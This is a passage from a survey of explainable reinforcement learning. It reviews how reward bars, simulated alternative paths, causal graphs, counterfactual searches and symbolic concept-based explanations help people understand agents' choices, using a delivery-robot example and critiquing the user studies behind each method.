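The researchers trained three driving agents with different priorities for their two user studies. One, for example, earned 8 points for driving fast, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per agent and then said which of two rewards mattered more to that agent. The participants came from an online marketplace and on average rated their knowledge of AI as low. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and three in the second. The table gives the share of correct answers.

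| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both paths | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies the combination did significantly better than videos or bars alone, which did not differ significantly from each other. The combination always came last in the second study, so practice may have helped there, but the first study didn't have this problem and found a similar gain.

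Videos and reward bars plausibly work well together. If a car changes lanes and then speeds up, a viewer can't tell from the video whether the agent expected a reward for the lane change or for the speed, but the bars show this. However, the group without videos saw bars only for the action the agent chose, while the combined group also saw them for the alternative. Some of the combined group's gain may therefore have come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from the videos.

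The low scores for each method alone are also a concern. Amitai and colleagues call them better than random, but guessing between two rewards should give 50%, unless the form offered other answers.

In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though the combination had helped them most. One participant wrote that it was "too confusing for me". This mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the earlier pilot, which asked people only what they preferred.

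### Alternatives that are longer or vaguer than one action

People don't always have a particular action in mind; the porter might just ask why the robot can't be a bit bolder. Saulières lists six works that compare an agent's course of action with an alternative one, and only two build the alternative from the user's question. Others search for it automatically, for example with an evolutionary algorithm.

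Language models make it easier to start from the user's own words. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that answers questions about an agent controlling two pumps and the water levels in four connected tanks. It can simulate three kinds of alternative:

- The user can name an action, such as a pump voltage, and have the agent hold it for a while.
- The user can describe a style. For "conservative", the system might move each pump only 30% of the way from its last setting to the one the agent chose.
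- The user can propose a whole different policy, such as simply switching the pumps on and off. A language model writes the code for it, and other models check and correct it.

In one test, the water level in a tank had first moved the wrong way, and the system simulated the opposite behaviour. This helped in that tank but worsened the same problem in another, and overall control was worse. This answer is useful because it shows the trade-off behind a choice that looked like a mistake. The best version of the system matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped users.

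*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model itself decide what to simulate. The model can use a driving simulator to test what would happen if a car turned, or if another car weren't there, and use each result to choose the next query. Removing a car is much like removing ball A in the psychology experiments. Across ten driving scenarios, these simulations raised the rated correctness of explanations from all five language models by at least 7.7%. Another language model rated the explanations, so it is still unclear how much people would benefit.

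### Where the simulation comes from

All of these methods need a way to simulate the alternative. COViz needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which exists for a driving game but often not for a real building. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also assume a simulator or a world model, a learned program that predicts how the world will change after an action.

A learned model is likely to be least accurate when it simulates the foil, which these explanations depend on. The agent usually avoids the foil, so the model may have little data about it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, add that such models tend to forget parts of the world that don't matter to the agent's policy.

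The errors can also make the foil look better than it is. Recordings of robots mostly show successes, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, note that models trained on them tend to predict success even for actions that fail. For example, a model might show an object rising with the robot's gripper after the gripper has missed it. When the researchers altered recorded actions and had several models predict the results, people found implausible interactions in 6% to 54% of the videos, depending on the model. Extra training on altered actions cut the rate for the researchers' own model from 48% to 6%, so the problem is at least partly fixable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, also warns that a generated video can show success where the real robot would have failed. With such a model, the porter might see the simulated robot cross the wet tiles safely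 and conclude that the real one is too cautious.

Another problem is that a simulated alternative to a past event may leave out things that would have happened anyway. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, give the example of a recorded drive in which a car comes out of a side street, and someone asks what would have happened if the recording vehicle had accelerated. World models usually receive only the part of the recording before the change, plus the new action, so they may produce a believable video in which the other car never appears. Two representative models failed in this way in simulated tests where the true answer was known. Adding evidence from the rest of the recording helped considerably.

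Whether a simulation should use hindsight depends on the question. An accident investigator needs to know what would have happened that day. The porter wants to know why the robot chose the long way, and the robot had to choose without information about whether it would slip. A forecast from the information the robot had at the junction suits the porter's question better than one that uses hindsight.

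### Seeing an outcome without its reason

Even a perfect simulator shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent predicted. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, the agent wrongly predicted that it would damage its own side. If it avoided an attack because of that prediction, an accurate simulation of the attack would show no damage to its side, so the viewer would learn that the agent was wrong but not why. Reward bars can show the mistaken prediction, which is another reason to combine them with simulation.

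Simulation is also little help when the foil is impossible. If the porter asks about the service door, the simulated robot stops in front of it. With van der Waa and colleagues' method, it might keep trying until the simulation ends, because the bonus fades with distance and the robot isn't moving. The porter would see that the door stays shut, but not that the robot needs a card.

Watching more of an agent's behaviour doesn't always help viewers understand it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested videos of agents acting in unfamiliar situations. Viewers identified the agent's behaviour correctly 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This was still significantly better than the results from two other ways of choosing what to show.

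Singh and colleagues argue that simulating the user's proposal explains little, because users often already know what they wanted the agent to do and what would have followed. They train a second world model that runs backwards and generates a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the proposed action. In their study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game and had to identify the cause, such as a missing or blocked object. Participants were right 64.9% of the time with the generated pictures and 26.5% without them. The comparison group saw no simulation of the alternative, so the study doesn't show that running the model backwards works better than running it forwards. The researchers also deliberately trained the agents so that a single change in the kitchen would make them fail.

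## Explaining a choice by its causes and by changed circumstances

A porter who watches a simulated robot slip in the corridor may not know why it slipped, and so may not know whether to fetch a mop or replace a light bulb. Some researchers therefore explain an agent's choices in causal terms, telling the user what an action brings about or what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise.

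As with simulation, the main argument for causal explanations comes from research on how people think. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* that people build mental models of cause and effect. A causal explanation gives them something to add to such a model. It is also practical, because someone who knows that water causes the slips can predict what the robot will do on other wet floors, and can change its route by drying this one.

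People also explain agents this way themselves. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and explained what they saw. The 240 explanations mostly mentioned the agent's actions and features of the situation. The next most common element was timing, often a future action that the current one would make possible. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and then attack.

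### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

Madumal and colleagues start from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable from its causes. The model can be drawn with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Their version, the action influence model, attaches an action to every arrow. The arrow applies only when the agent takes that action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The variables at the ends of the chains of arrows represent rewards.

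In a graph for the delivery robot, the arrow from "wet floor" to "slips" would carry the action "enter the corridor", since the water makes no difference to a robot that goes another way. The equation would be

$$\text{expected slips}=0.5\times\text{wet floor}$$

where "wet floor" is 1 or 0. A 1 gives the corridor its value of 2 and a 0 gives 6, so the same equation also shows what would happen on a dry floor.

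A person has to draw the graph, but a program fits the equations while the agent trains. It stores what the agent did and what happened next, and updates only the equations for the action the agent took. Linear equations predicted the agent's next action correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the model could not handle accurately.

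To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. Long chains could overwhelm the user, so Madumal and colleagues define a "minimally complete explanation" that keeps only the first link, which gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last, which gives the goal. Suppose the delivery robot calls a lift, the lift arrives, the robot reaches the second floor, then the right office, and delivers the parcel. The porter would hear that the robot called the lift to make it come, and that the goal is to reach the office and deliver the parcel. The explanation would leave out the second floor, even if that was the part the porter didn't understand. The program applies the same rule to everyone because Madumal and colleagues assume it doesn't know what the user already knows.

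### Supply depots or barracks

In the researchers' main example, a StarCraft II agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. Barracks train soldiers. Supply depots don't fight, but a player needs them to support a larger army. The agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The program finds its answer as follows:

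1. It traces the chain for the action the agent took. More supply depots allow more units, which destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.
2. It traces the chain for the foil. More barracks also lead to more units and more destruction.
3. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would have been the best choice. These match the actual conditions except that there are 3 supply depots instead of 1.
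4. It drops everything the two cases share, which leaves 1 supply depot against 3.

A template then turns this into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the most useful part of the result, which is that the agent has one depot and would build barracks if it had three. It doesn't mention barracks at all.

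### What 120 people learned

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those who received explanations could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action and saw a written answer with the relevant part of a graph. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

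| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None, only the video | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables, such as "this action is likely to increase that variable" | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

The group with the ordinary causal explanations did significantly better than the first two groups. The group with the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so the people who saw only the video had learned little that helped them predict the agent. The causal group's advantage remained when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know".

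Participants also rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but not for how well they felt they understood the agent. The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust, measured by participants' confidence in the agent and their ratings of its predictability, reliability and safety. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with an agent to trust it, or that this one was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, an explanation that raised trust in it would have been harmful.

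The results of the 2020 follow-up were weaker. Its 90 participants each saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II, with a different kind of explanation for each. The original causal explanations clearly raised the share of correct answers in only one scenario, from 38% to about half, and even that result was borderline on a second statistical test. A new version also named the future action that the current one would enable, such as training soldiers to make an attack possible. Participants did better with this version than with no explanation in all three scenarios. They did better with it than with the original version only in a scenario where they had to choose their own next action to help the agent, with 81% correct against 50%.

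### Good reasons that the agent may not have had

The follow-up also identified a more basic problem, which is that the equations describe the agent's environment rather than its policy. They can therefore show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. Suppose the delivery robot learned in training to avoid grey tiles, and the corridor happens to have them. The graph would still link the wet floor to slips, so the porter would get a sensible reason that played no part in the choice. If the porter then mopped up the water, the robot would still take the long way. To fix this, the follow-up takes the reasons from a simplified copy of the policy, then uses the causal graph to remove irrelevant ones and add the agent's goal.

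### Who draws the graph

Madumal and colleagues argue that drawing a causal graph of which variables affect which others is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that engineers can check the graph against data. But they drew all their graphs by hand, and they concede in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that this may not be feasible for larger problems.

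In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) use a program to find the arrows instead. For each pair of variables, the program tests whether the present value of one helps predict the next value of the other when all the remaining variables are known, and draws an arrow if it does. People still have to choose the variables, and the program can learn only from situations the agent has been in.

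In a StarCraft II task about producing soldiers, the learned graph correctly showed that supply depots make barracks possible. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. According to Yu and colleagues, the agent had not tried building extra workers often enough to reveal the link. Because the agent learned its policy with the help of the same model, a developer could learn something true about the agent from the missing arrow, but a player who relied on the graph would be wrong about the game.

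The delivery robot could have the same problem. If it rarely crossed wet floors in training, the arrow the porter needs, from "wet floor" to "slips", might be missing.

Learned graphs can also contain arrows that shouldn't be there. When Yu and colleagues skipped the tests and relied on a neural network's weights, they got explanations such as supply depots naturally increasing in number over time. Leaving out a variable can also produce a false arrow. Suppose cleaners mop the corridor only in the evening, when the lights are dim, and the engineers have left wetness out of the graph. The program might then draw an arrow from dim light to slips, and the porter would replace the bulbs without preventing any slips.

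In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) raise a different objection to action influence models. They argue that in a game with many units, arrows tied to actions are often obvious. Attacking units will always have an arrow to the enemy's base because they can only attack. Their method instead links strategic quantities, such as the numbers of barracks and of each type of soldier, and estimates how a change in one affects the next change in another while the rest stay the same.

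This assumes that the graph includes every relevant variable, and experts still have to choose them. For instance, the researchers added elapsed time so that the program would not infer a causal link between two things just because they happen at the same stage of a game. They tested the graphs on eight people with years of experience in strategy games, who made eight correct predictions out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without them. But one of the players needed help to see that two arrows in a loop showed a trade-off and not a contradiction.

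### Searching for circumstances that would change the choice

Another approach looks for a situation in which the agent would do what the user expected, without using a causal graph. In supervised learning, programs usually search for the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, argue that this can mislead in reinforcement learning, because two situations, such as a robot on either side of a locked door, may look almost the same and still be many steps apart.

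Their program searches for a sequence of actions *A* that leads from the current state *x* to a new state in which the agent would choose the user's action *a′*. It looks for the sequence with the lowest score on

$$L(x,A,a')=\alpha R(x,A)+\beta F(x,A)+\gamma S(x,A,a')$$

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of three measures:

- *R* is the number of actions needed to reach the new state.
- *F* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself, which the program estimates from the Q-values. It keeps the search away from situations that this agent would hardly ever get into.
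- *S* is 1 minus the probability that the agent really would choose *a′* at the end, given that other things may change on the way. The program runs each sequence several times to estimate this.

The researchers compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to generate an altered version of the current state. One test used a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls that block its path can grow back. The agent chose the requested action in all the states that RACCER found, but in only 58% of those that GANterfactual-RL generated.

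However, RACCER found no answer for about a quarter of the questions. Of these 123 questions, 80 were about an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. It makes sense that the search failed in those cases, but users who ask about such actions may most need an explanation.

In the user study, 121 people saw explanations from one of the two methods. Those who saw RACCER's predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for those who saw the other method's, a small but statistically significant difference. RACCER was no better at helping people tell which of two agents gave more weight to cost and which to speed. With RACCER, 53% chose correctly, against 59% with the other method, but this difference was not significant. People also did not find RACCER's explanations significantly more trustworthy or easier to act on. The study had no group without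 explanations, so it can't show how much either method helps.

### Changes the user can make

RACCER is also limited for someone like the porter because it searches through the agent's actions, even though Gajcin and Dusparic describe the sequence of actions as steps for the user to carry out. Suppose the robot has another parcel to deliver nearby, and the floor usually dries in the meantime. RACCER could find that the robot would take the corridor after that delivery, but it couldn't find that the porter should mop the floor, because the robot can't mop.

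The smallest change isn't always the most useful one either. If *p* is the chance of a slip, the corridor is worth 6 − 8*p*, which is more than 3 when *p* is below 37.5%. An explanation based on the smallest change would therefore be that the robot would take the corridor if the chance of a slip fell from 50% to just under 37.5%. That is true, but it doesn't help the porter much, because people don't mop a floor to reach an exact chance of slipping. People also don't seem to judge explanations only by how small the change is. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which was not about reinforcement learning, reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the explanation with the closest alternative in only 64% of cases.

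It may also help to know which changes would not be enough. In *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) generate "even if" explanations, for example that the robot would take the long way even if the chance of a slip fell to 40%. They distinguish changes the agent can make from changes it can't, such as the weather, but their search doesn't favor either kind. In their study of 90 people, those who saw explanations from the two versions of this method predicted the agent's actions correctly 78% and 75% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw explanations from an older method. The differences were not significant.

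*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) includes one version of RACCER that looks for changes from now on and another that looks for changes in the past. The porter can act on the first kind, while someone investigating an accident might need the second. In a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, RACCER took between 35 seconds and more than three minutes to find an explanation, depending on the version, which is probably longer than the porter would wait. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond after many hours of training, but 18% of its explanations described impossible situations, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for.

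*From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for smart homes and similar environments, found that when nobody can change the circumstances behind a choice, a counterfactual explanation differs from an ordinary causal one only in its wording. The study tested this with only 17 people, but the point doesn't depend on the sample size. "If it had not rained, the robot would have gone outside" gives the porter no more to act on than "the robot stayed inside because of the rain".

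### Showing how the surroundings should have looked

Singh and colleagues, who generate pictures of the world the agent would have needed, designed their method for people who can't retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. Their reverse model learns from the same experience as the ordinary, forward one, but in the opposite order, and estimates

$$\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

The reverse model gives the probability of each earlier state, given the action and the state that followed. When a user proposes an action, the forward model predicts its result, and the reverse model then produces an earlier scene that could have led to that result. The porter might see a picture of the junction with a dry corridor. Unlike RACCER, the method does not separately check that the agent would choose the action in that scene. It relies on having learned from scenes in which the agent took similar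 actions.

The researchers randomly assigned 37 people to see the generated pictures and 33 to a control group. Both groups watched the videos of failed coffee-making and saw four snapshots of each attempt. Next to each snapshot, the first group also saw a picture of how the scene should have looked. Participants named the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

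| What the researchers had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |

The results supported all four hypotheses. People with the pictures identified the causes more accurately than the control group, were more satisfied with the explanations, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding, all by statistically significant margins. They took no longer than the control group.

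The task suited the method well, though. Each agent failed because of a single change to the kitchen, so participants only had to spot the difference between two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked just as well. It is also unclear whether the increase in trust was a good thing, since participants had just watched the agents fail.

With pictures, designers don't have to name the variables, but users have to work out which difference matters. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, nearly three-quarters of the people with pictures still gave the wrong answer. Singh and colleagues expect that users could also learn to control an agent by changing its surroundings, but they haven't tested this. Participants only had to say what had gone wrong and had no chance to fix it.

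## Simplified symbolic models in the user's own vocabulary

A program can also answer in words instead of pictures. It could tell the porter directly what the problem is, with a sentence such as "the robot loses at least 5 points by crossing the wet stretch". To produce this sentence, the program needs a way to recognise a wet floor in the robot's readings and a small model of the task written in the porter's words.

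### Who should do the translating

Sreedharan and colleagues, who named the problem of vocabulary mismatch, argue that an AI system is responsible for explaining its decisions in the user's vocabulary, however it reaches them. They take no position on whether the system itself should reason with symbols such as words. Even if the delivery robot chose its routes with a neural network in which nothing corresponds to "wet", it would need a separate symbolic model to explain those routes to the porter.

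In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue for a symbolic vocabulary that people and machines share. People could instead learn to read the system's internal representations, but the researchers consider this a poor way to design our future. People and machines could also exchange raw material such as images and videos, but this puts a heavy load on the person in tasks with many steps. Even basketball players, who learn mostly by doing, have names for their moves. The researchers add that symbols a system invents for its own use are unsuitable, because there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. A shared vocabulary also lets people instruct the system, so a porter who hears about wet floors could tell the robot to keep off them.

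This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but there is some evidence for it from image classification. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study in which 50 people looked at two image classifiers. One relied on the object in each picture and the other on a caption printed below it. Only 52% of people could tell which was which from saliency maps, about what guessing would give. With scores for how much each concept mattered, they were almost always right. This result may not carry over to routes, because a route involves a series of decisions and classifying a picture involves only one.

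### From words to classifiers

Sreedharan and colleagues' method starts with a list of concepts, which are yes-or-no properties such as "the floor ahead is wet". For each concept, someone provides examples of states where it holds and states where it doesn't. A program uses these examples to train a concept classifier, whose input is the agent's internal state, which can be an image, the memory of a game console or the activity inside a neural network. For a neural network, as Yeh and colleagues explain, the program can look for a flat boundary that separates the network's activity on the two sets of examples. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents the concept.

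With these classifiers, the program can represent any state *s* as the list of concepts that hold in it, $\mathbb{C}(s)$. Just before the wet stretch, the list might be "carrying a parcel", "in the corridor" and "wet floor ahead". The program can also build compound concepts, such as "not wet" or "wet or icy", without more examples.

The user then proposes a foil as a sequence of actions, and the program tries it in the agent's model of the task. This model can be a simulator or a neural network, as long as the program can try actions in it and see the results. If the foil fails, the program searches for a missing precondition. If the foil works but has a higher cost than the agent's plan, the program explains the cost.

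### A model of only the relevant part

A complete symbolic model would list what every action requires, changes and costs in every part of the building. It would be hard to learn, and the porter would not read it. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore learn only the preconditions or costs needed to answer the question, and only from states near the agent's plan and the foil. The program collects these states by starting somewhere on one of the two routes and taking random actions for a limited number of steps.

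The result should be part of what they call a local symbolic approximation. Let $\hat{S}$ be the set of nearby states, $T(s,a)$ the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and $\mathcal{C}(s,a)$ the cost of doing so. The symbolic model has its own version of the action, $a^{\mathbb{C}}$, and of the cost, $\mathcal{C}^{\mathbb{C}}$, which work only with lists of concepts. For every state in $\hat{S}$ and every action, two equations must hold:

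$$a^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s))=\mathbb{C}(T(s,a))\qquad\qquad \mathcal{C}^{\mathbb{C}}(\mathbb{C}(s),a)=\mathcal{C}(s,a)$$

Under the equation on the left, acting and then describing the result must give the same description as describing the state and then predicting the result from that description. If the robot leaves the wet stretch, for example, the symbolic model must predict from the concepts alone that the floor under the robot is now dry. The equation on the right requires the costs to match. A further condition defines the symbolic goal as the concepts that all nearby goal states share.

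If $\hat{S}$ includes every state on both routes, the symbolic model ranks the routes in the same order as the agent's model. It can therefore answer the porter's question correctly without covering the rest of the building. The porter shouldn't apply that answer everywhere, though, because a cost learned on smooth corridor tiles may be wrong for the rough concrete in the basement.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a local symbolic approximation always exists when the numbers of nearby states and actions are finite. However, the proof gives every state its own concept. A vocabulary of names like "state 4,317" would satisfy both equations, but the porter couldn't use it. An exact model may not exist in the porter's own words. If "wet" isn't in the vocabulary, a wet spot and a dry one can have the same description, and no single cost is right for both.

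### The least an action can cost

To keep explanations short, the program reports a lower limit on the cost of each action. The researchers call this the abstract cost function:

$$\mathcal{C}^{abs}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a)=\min\{\mathcal{C}^{\mathbb{C}}(s,a)\mid\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}\subseteq s\}$$

Here *s* is a list of concepts, and the formula gives the minimum cost of action *a* across all states where the concepts $c_1$ to $c_k$ all hold. Adding a concept narrows the set of states, so the minimum can rise but never fall.

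Lower limits are useful because they add up. If the limits for all the steps of the foil come to more than the plan costs, the foil must be worse, whatever else is true of the states along the way. The program looks for the concepts to mention with a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step without considering all combinations:

1. It starts by allowing one concept for each step of the foil.
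2. At each step, it looks at the concepts that hold there and picks the one with the highest minimum cost.
3. It adds up these minimums and stops if the total is more than the plan costs.
4. Otherwise it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on up to the whole vocabulary.

For the delivery robot, count each move as a cost of 1 and charge the risk of a slip at its expected cost of 4. The long way costs 7. Suppose again that the robot would cross the wet stretch on its second move in the corridor, and that three concepts hold at that point:

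| Concept | Least cost of a move when it holds |
|---|---|
| Carrying a parcel | 1 |
| In the corridor | 1 |
| Wet floor ahead | 5 |

The robot often carries parcels over dry floors, and most of the corridor is dry, so the first two concepts guarantee only a cost of 1. The program picks "wet floor ahead", which guarantees a cost of at least 5. The other three moves cost at least 1 each, so the corridor costs at least 8. The long way costs 7, so the search stops. The porter can now learn that the corridor costs more than the long way because crossing a wet stretch costs at least 5.

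Sometimes one concept isn't enough. If the robot slipped only when carrying something heavy, some wet crossings would have a cost of just 1, so the minimum cost for "wet floor ahead" would also be 1. The program would find the explanation in the next round, when it could combine "wet floor ahead" with "carrying a heavy parcel".

In practice, the program uses the lowest cost among the states it has sampled in place of the true minimum. More samples can only lower this figure, so with too few of them, "at least 5" may be false. Classifier errors can also make the figure too low. If the classifier mistakes one dry spot for a wet one, the program will record a "wet" crossing with a cost of 1 and can no longer give the explanation. The version that the researchers tested therefore treats the classifiers' outputs as uncertain evidence and attaches a probability to each explanation.

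### Where the words came from

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the cost explanations on two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one, a push costs 10 instead of 1 unless the player has turned on a switch. In the other, a push costs 10 on certain pink cells.

To gather a vocabulary, the researchers asked graduate students who didn't know the research to play the game in a web browser. After seeing three example concepts from Pac-Man, the students described the concepts they thought were relevant to particular actions. Six students produced 25 different concepts for the switch version, and seven produced 38 for the version with pink cells. The researchers merged duplicates, left out descriptions of strategy and dropped a few concepts they couldn't understand. They then used the concepts that came up often enough in play, 18 for the switch version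 and 32 for the version with pink cells.

The students supplied the words, and the researchers wrote a script for each concept to find states where it held, collecting an average of about 200 positive examples per concept. The classifiers therefore learned the researchers' interpretation of the students' words. Their accuracy was 99.46% in the switch version and 99.34% in the other. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the researchers chose ten concepts per screen themselves, it was 99.72%.

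These figures may overstate how well the classifiers work, at least for Sokoban, where all the remaining samples served as negative examples. If a concept holds in one state out of a hundred, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time. Still, the search found the expected explanation in both versions.

### Which explanations people preferred

The researchers then asked whether people want this kind of explanation. For proposals that fail, 20 students compared a symbolic explanation, which named the missing concept, with an answer that only showed the state in which the action failed. Nineteen found the symbolic explanation more useful. For proposals that cost more, another 20 students chose between an explanation of how concepts affect costs and a list of what each step of the foil would cost. In the main results, 16 chose the symbolic explanation. The paper's appendix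 gives the number as 14, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

People preferred the longer answer, even though research on explanation suggests that people like short ones. A list of costs, like rewards split by time, would show the porter which move is the problem but not why, so it makes sense that people would accept a longer answer to get the reason.

However, the participants were students, and about half had some background in AI. They also didn't find the symbolic explanations fully complete, rating their completeness 3.5 out of 5 for failures and 3.2 for costs. A few wanted to know more about the task, such as which actions would have been possible. The study compared symbolic explanations only with answers that gave no reason, not with reward bars or videos, and it measured preference rather than understanding. A separate Sokoban experiment did test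 understanding, but only for missing preconditions, so there is no evidence that the cost explanations improve understanding.

### When a word is missing

If the porter's vocabulary doesn't include "wet", the program may be unable to explain the robot's choice. Every combination of the remaining concepts might guarantee only that each move costs at least 1, which gives the corridor a total of at least 4. If the program tries the whole vocabulary and can't raise that guaranteed total above 7, it reports that the vocabulary is too small. This is a strength of the method, because the system doesn't have to invent a reason.

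The check can miss a gap, though. Suppose a noticeboard hangs beside the only wet stretch, and "next to the noticeboard" is in the vocabulary. All the sampled moves past the noticeboard would cost 5, so the program would accept the noticeboard as the explanation. The porter might take it down and find that the robot still goes the long way. Sampling only nearby states makes such coincidences more likely, and the program can't use probabilities to distinguish two concepts that always occur together in the samples. The researchers assumed in their calculations that concepts were independent, but found that many of the concepts people listed for Sokoban were correlated.

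Yeh and colleagues describe a way to test a vocabulary as a whole instead of one question at a time. Their completeness score measures how well one can predict the right answer from the concepts alone, compared with the full model:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{best accuracy using only the concepts}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. In one of their examples, a model answers "yes" when an odd number of features are present, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The score is 1 when the vocabulary has a concept for every feature, but it falls to 0 if even one concept is missing.

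Once the system detects that a word is missing, it can ask the user for more concepts, but many of the user's suggestions may be irrelevant. Sreedharan and colleagues propose giving a hint, such as a saliency map that highlights the part of the state that seems to matter. The porter might see the middle of the corridor highlighted and say that the floor is wet there. The system would then test whether "wet" accounts for the cost, rather than relying on the map.

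The new concept also needs a classifier. In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) train the classifier with fewer examples by using the new concept's link to a concept the system already knows. In their test, a user of a Minecraft-like game wants the agent to stay out of a storage area. The agent has no concept of being in that area, but it does have the concept "has the broken ladder", and the user explains that an agent must be in the storage area to pick up the ladder. The program lets the agent wander until it gets the ladder, then takes the state just before as a likely example of being in the storage area. It looks for more examples in nearby states, since most concepts stay true for several steps, and for counterexamples in random states, since most concepts are rarely true. For the delivery robot, the program could look for examples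 of wet floors in the states just before a slip.

The program needed 303 yes-or-no answers when the link was direct. When it had to go through one or two other unknown concepts, it needed about 380, and the user also had to mark the relevant part of 15 or 30 images. On all ten maps, the trained agents then completed the task without entering the storage area. A simulated user who never made mistakes gave the answers, so real people might need to give more. Answering 300 questions is also a lot of work for a porter. But the system keeps the classifier, so the next porter who mentions the concept won't have to teach it again.

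Sometimes the user has no word for a concept that the explanation needs. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this to happen with systems that surpass people at a task, and suggest that these systems may have to teach users new concepts, much as tutoring software does.

### Slips that happen only sometimes

Sreedharan and colleagues designed the method for settings where an action always has the same result. In the paper's appendix, they suggest extending it to actions with random results by simulating the foil several times and using the best case, the worst case, or the most likely cases. The search for costs would stay the same.

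This doesn't work well for the delivery robot. In the best case, it crosses the corridor without slipping at a cost of 4, so the porter's proposal looks better than the long way. In the worst case, it slips and the corridor costs 12, so the long way looks better. But a detour of 10 moves would also look better than the corridor in the worst case, and the robot would choose the corridor over that detour because the corridor costs 8 on average.

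The minimum in the abstract cost function causes another problem. Half of all wet crossings cost only 1, so the program would soon observe one, and the guaranteed cost of crossing a wet stretch would drop to 1. The search would then fail and wrongly report that the vocabulary lacks the right word. Using each action's expected cost, as in the calculation above, solves this, but "at least 5" is then true only on average.

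### The cost of labelling

Providing all the concepts and examples would exhaust a single porter. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared database of concepts for each kind of task, as other researchers have done for medical images. For everyday scenes, existing object-recognition programs could identify some of the concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people mostly agree on the meaning of everyday words, so labels from strangers will often be good enough, but specialised words may need labels from the people who use them.

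Labelling takes far more work if the agent has to use the concepts. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the agent turns the state into concepts, and another uses only those concepts to choose an action. The concepts are therefore certain to affect the choice, but earlier versions needed labels throughout training. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) report in *LICORICE* that one such method used between 1 million and 15 million labels per game.

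Their own method used between 300 and 5,000 and still earned almost the maximum reward in five games. It saves labels in several ways:

- It spreads the labelling over the whole of training, because an improving agent reaches situations that a beginner never sees.
- It skips many of the states that follow one another, since they look almost the same.
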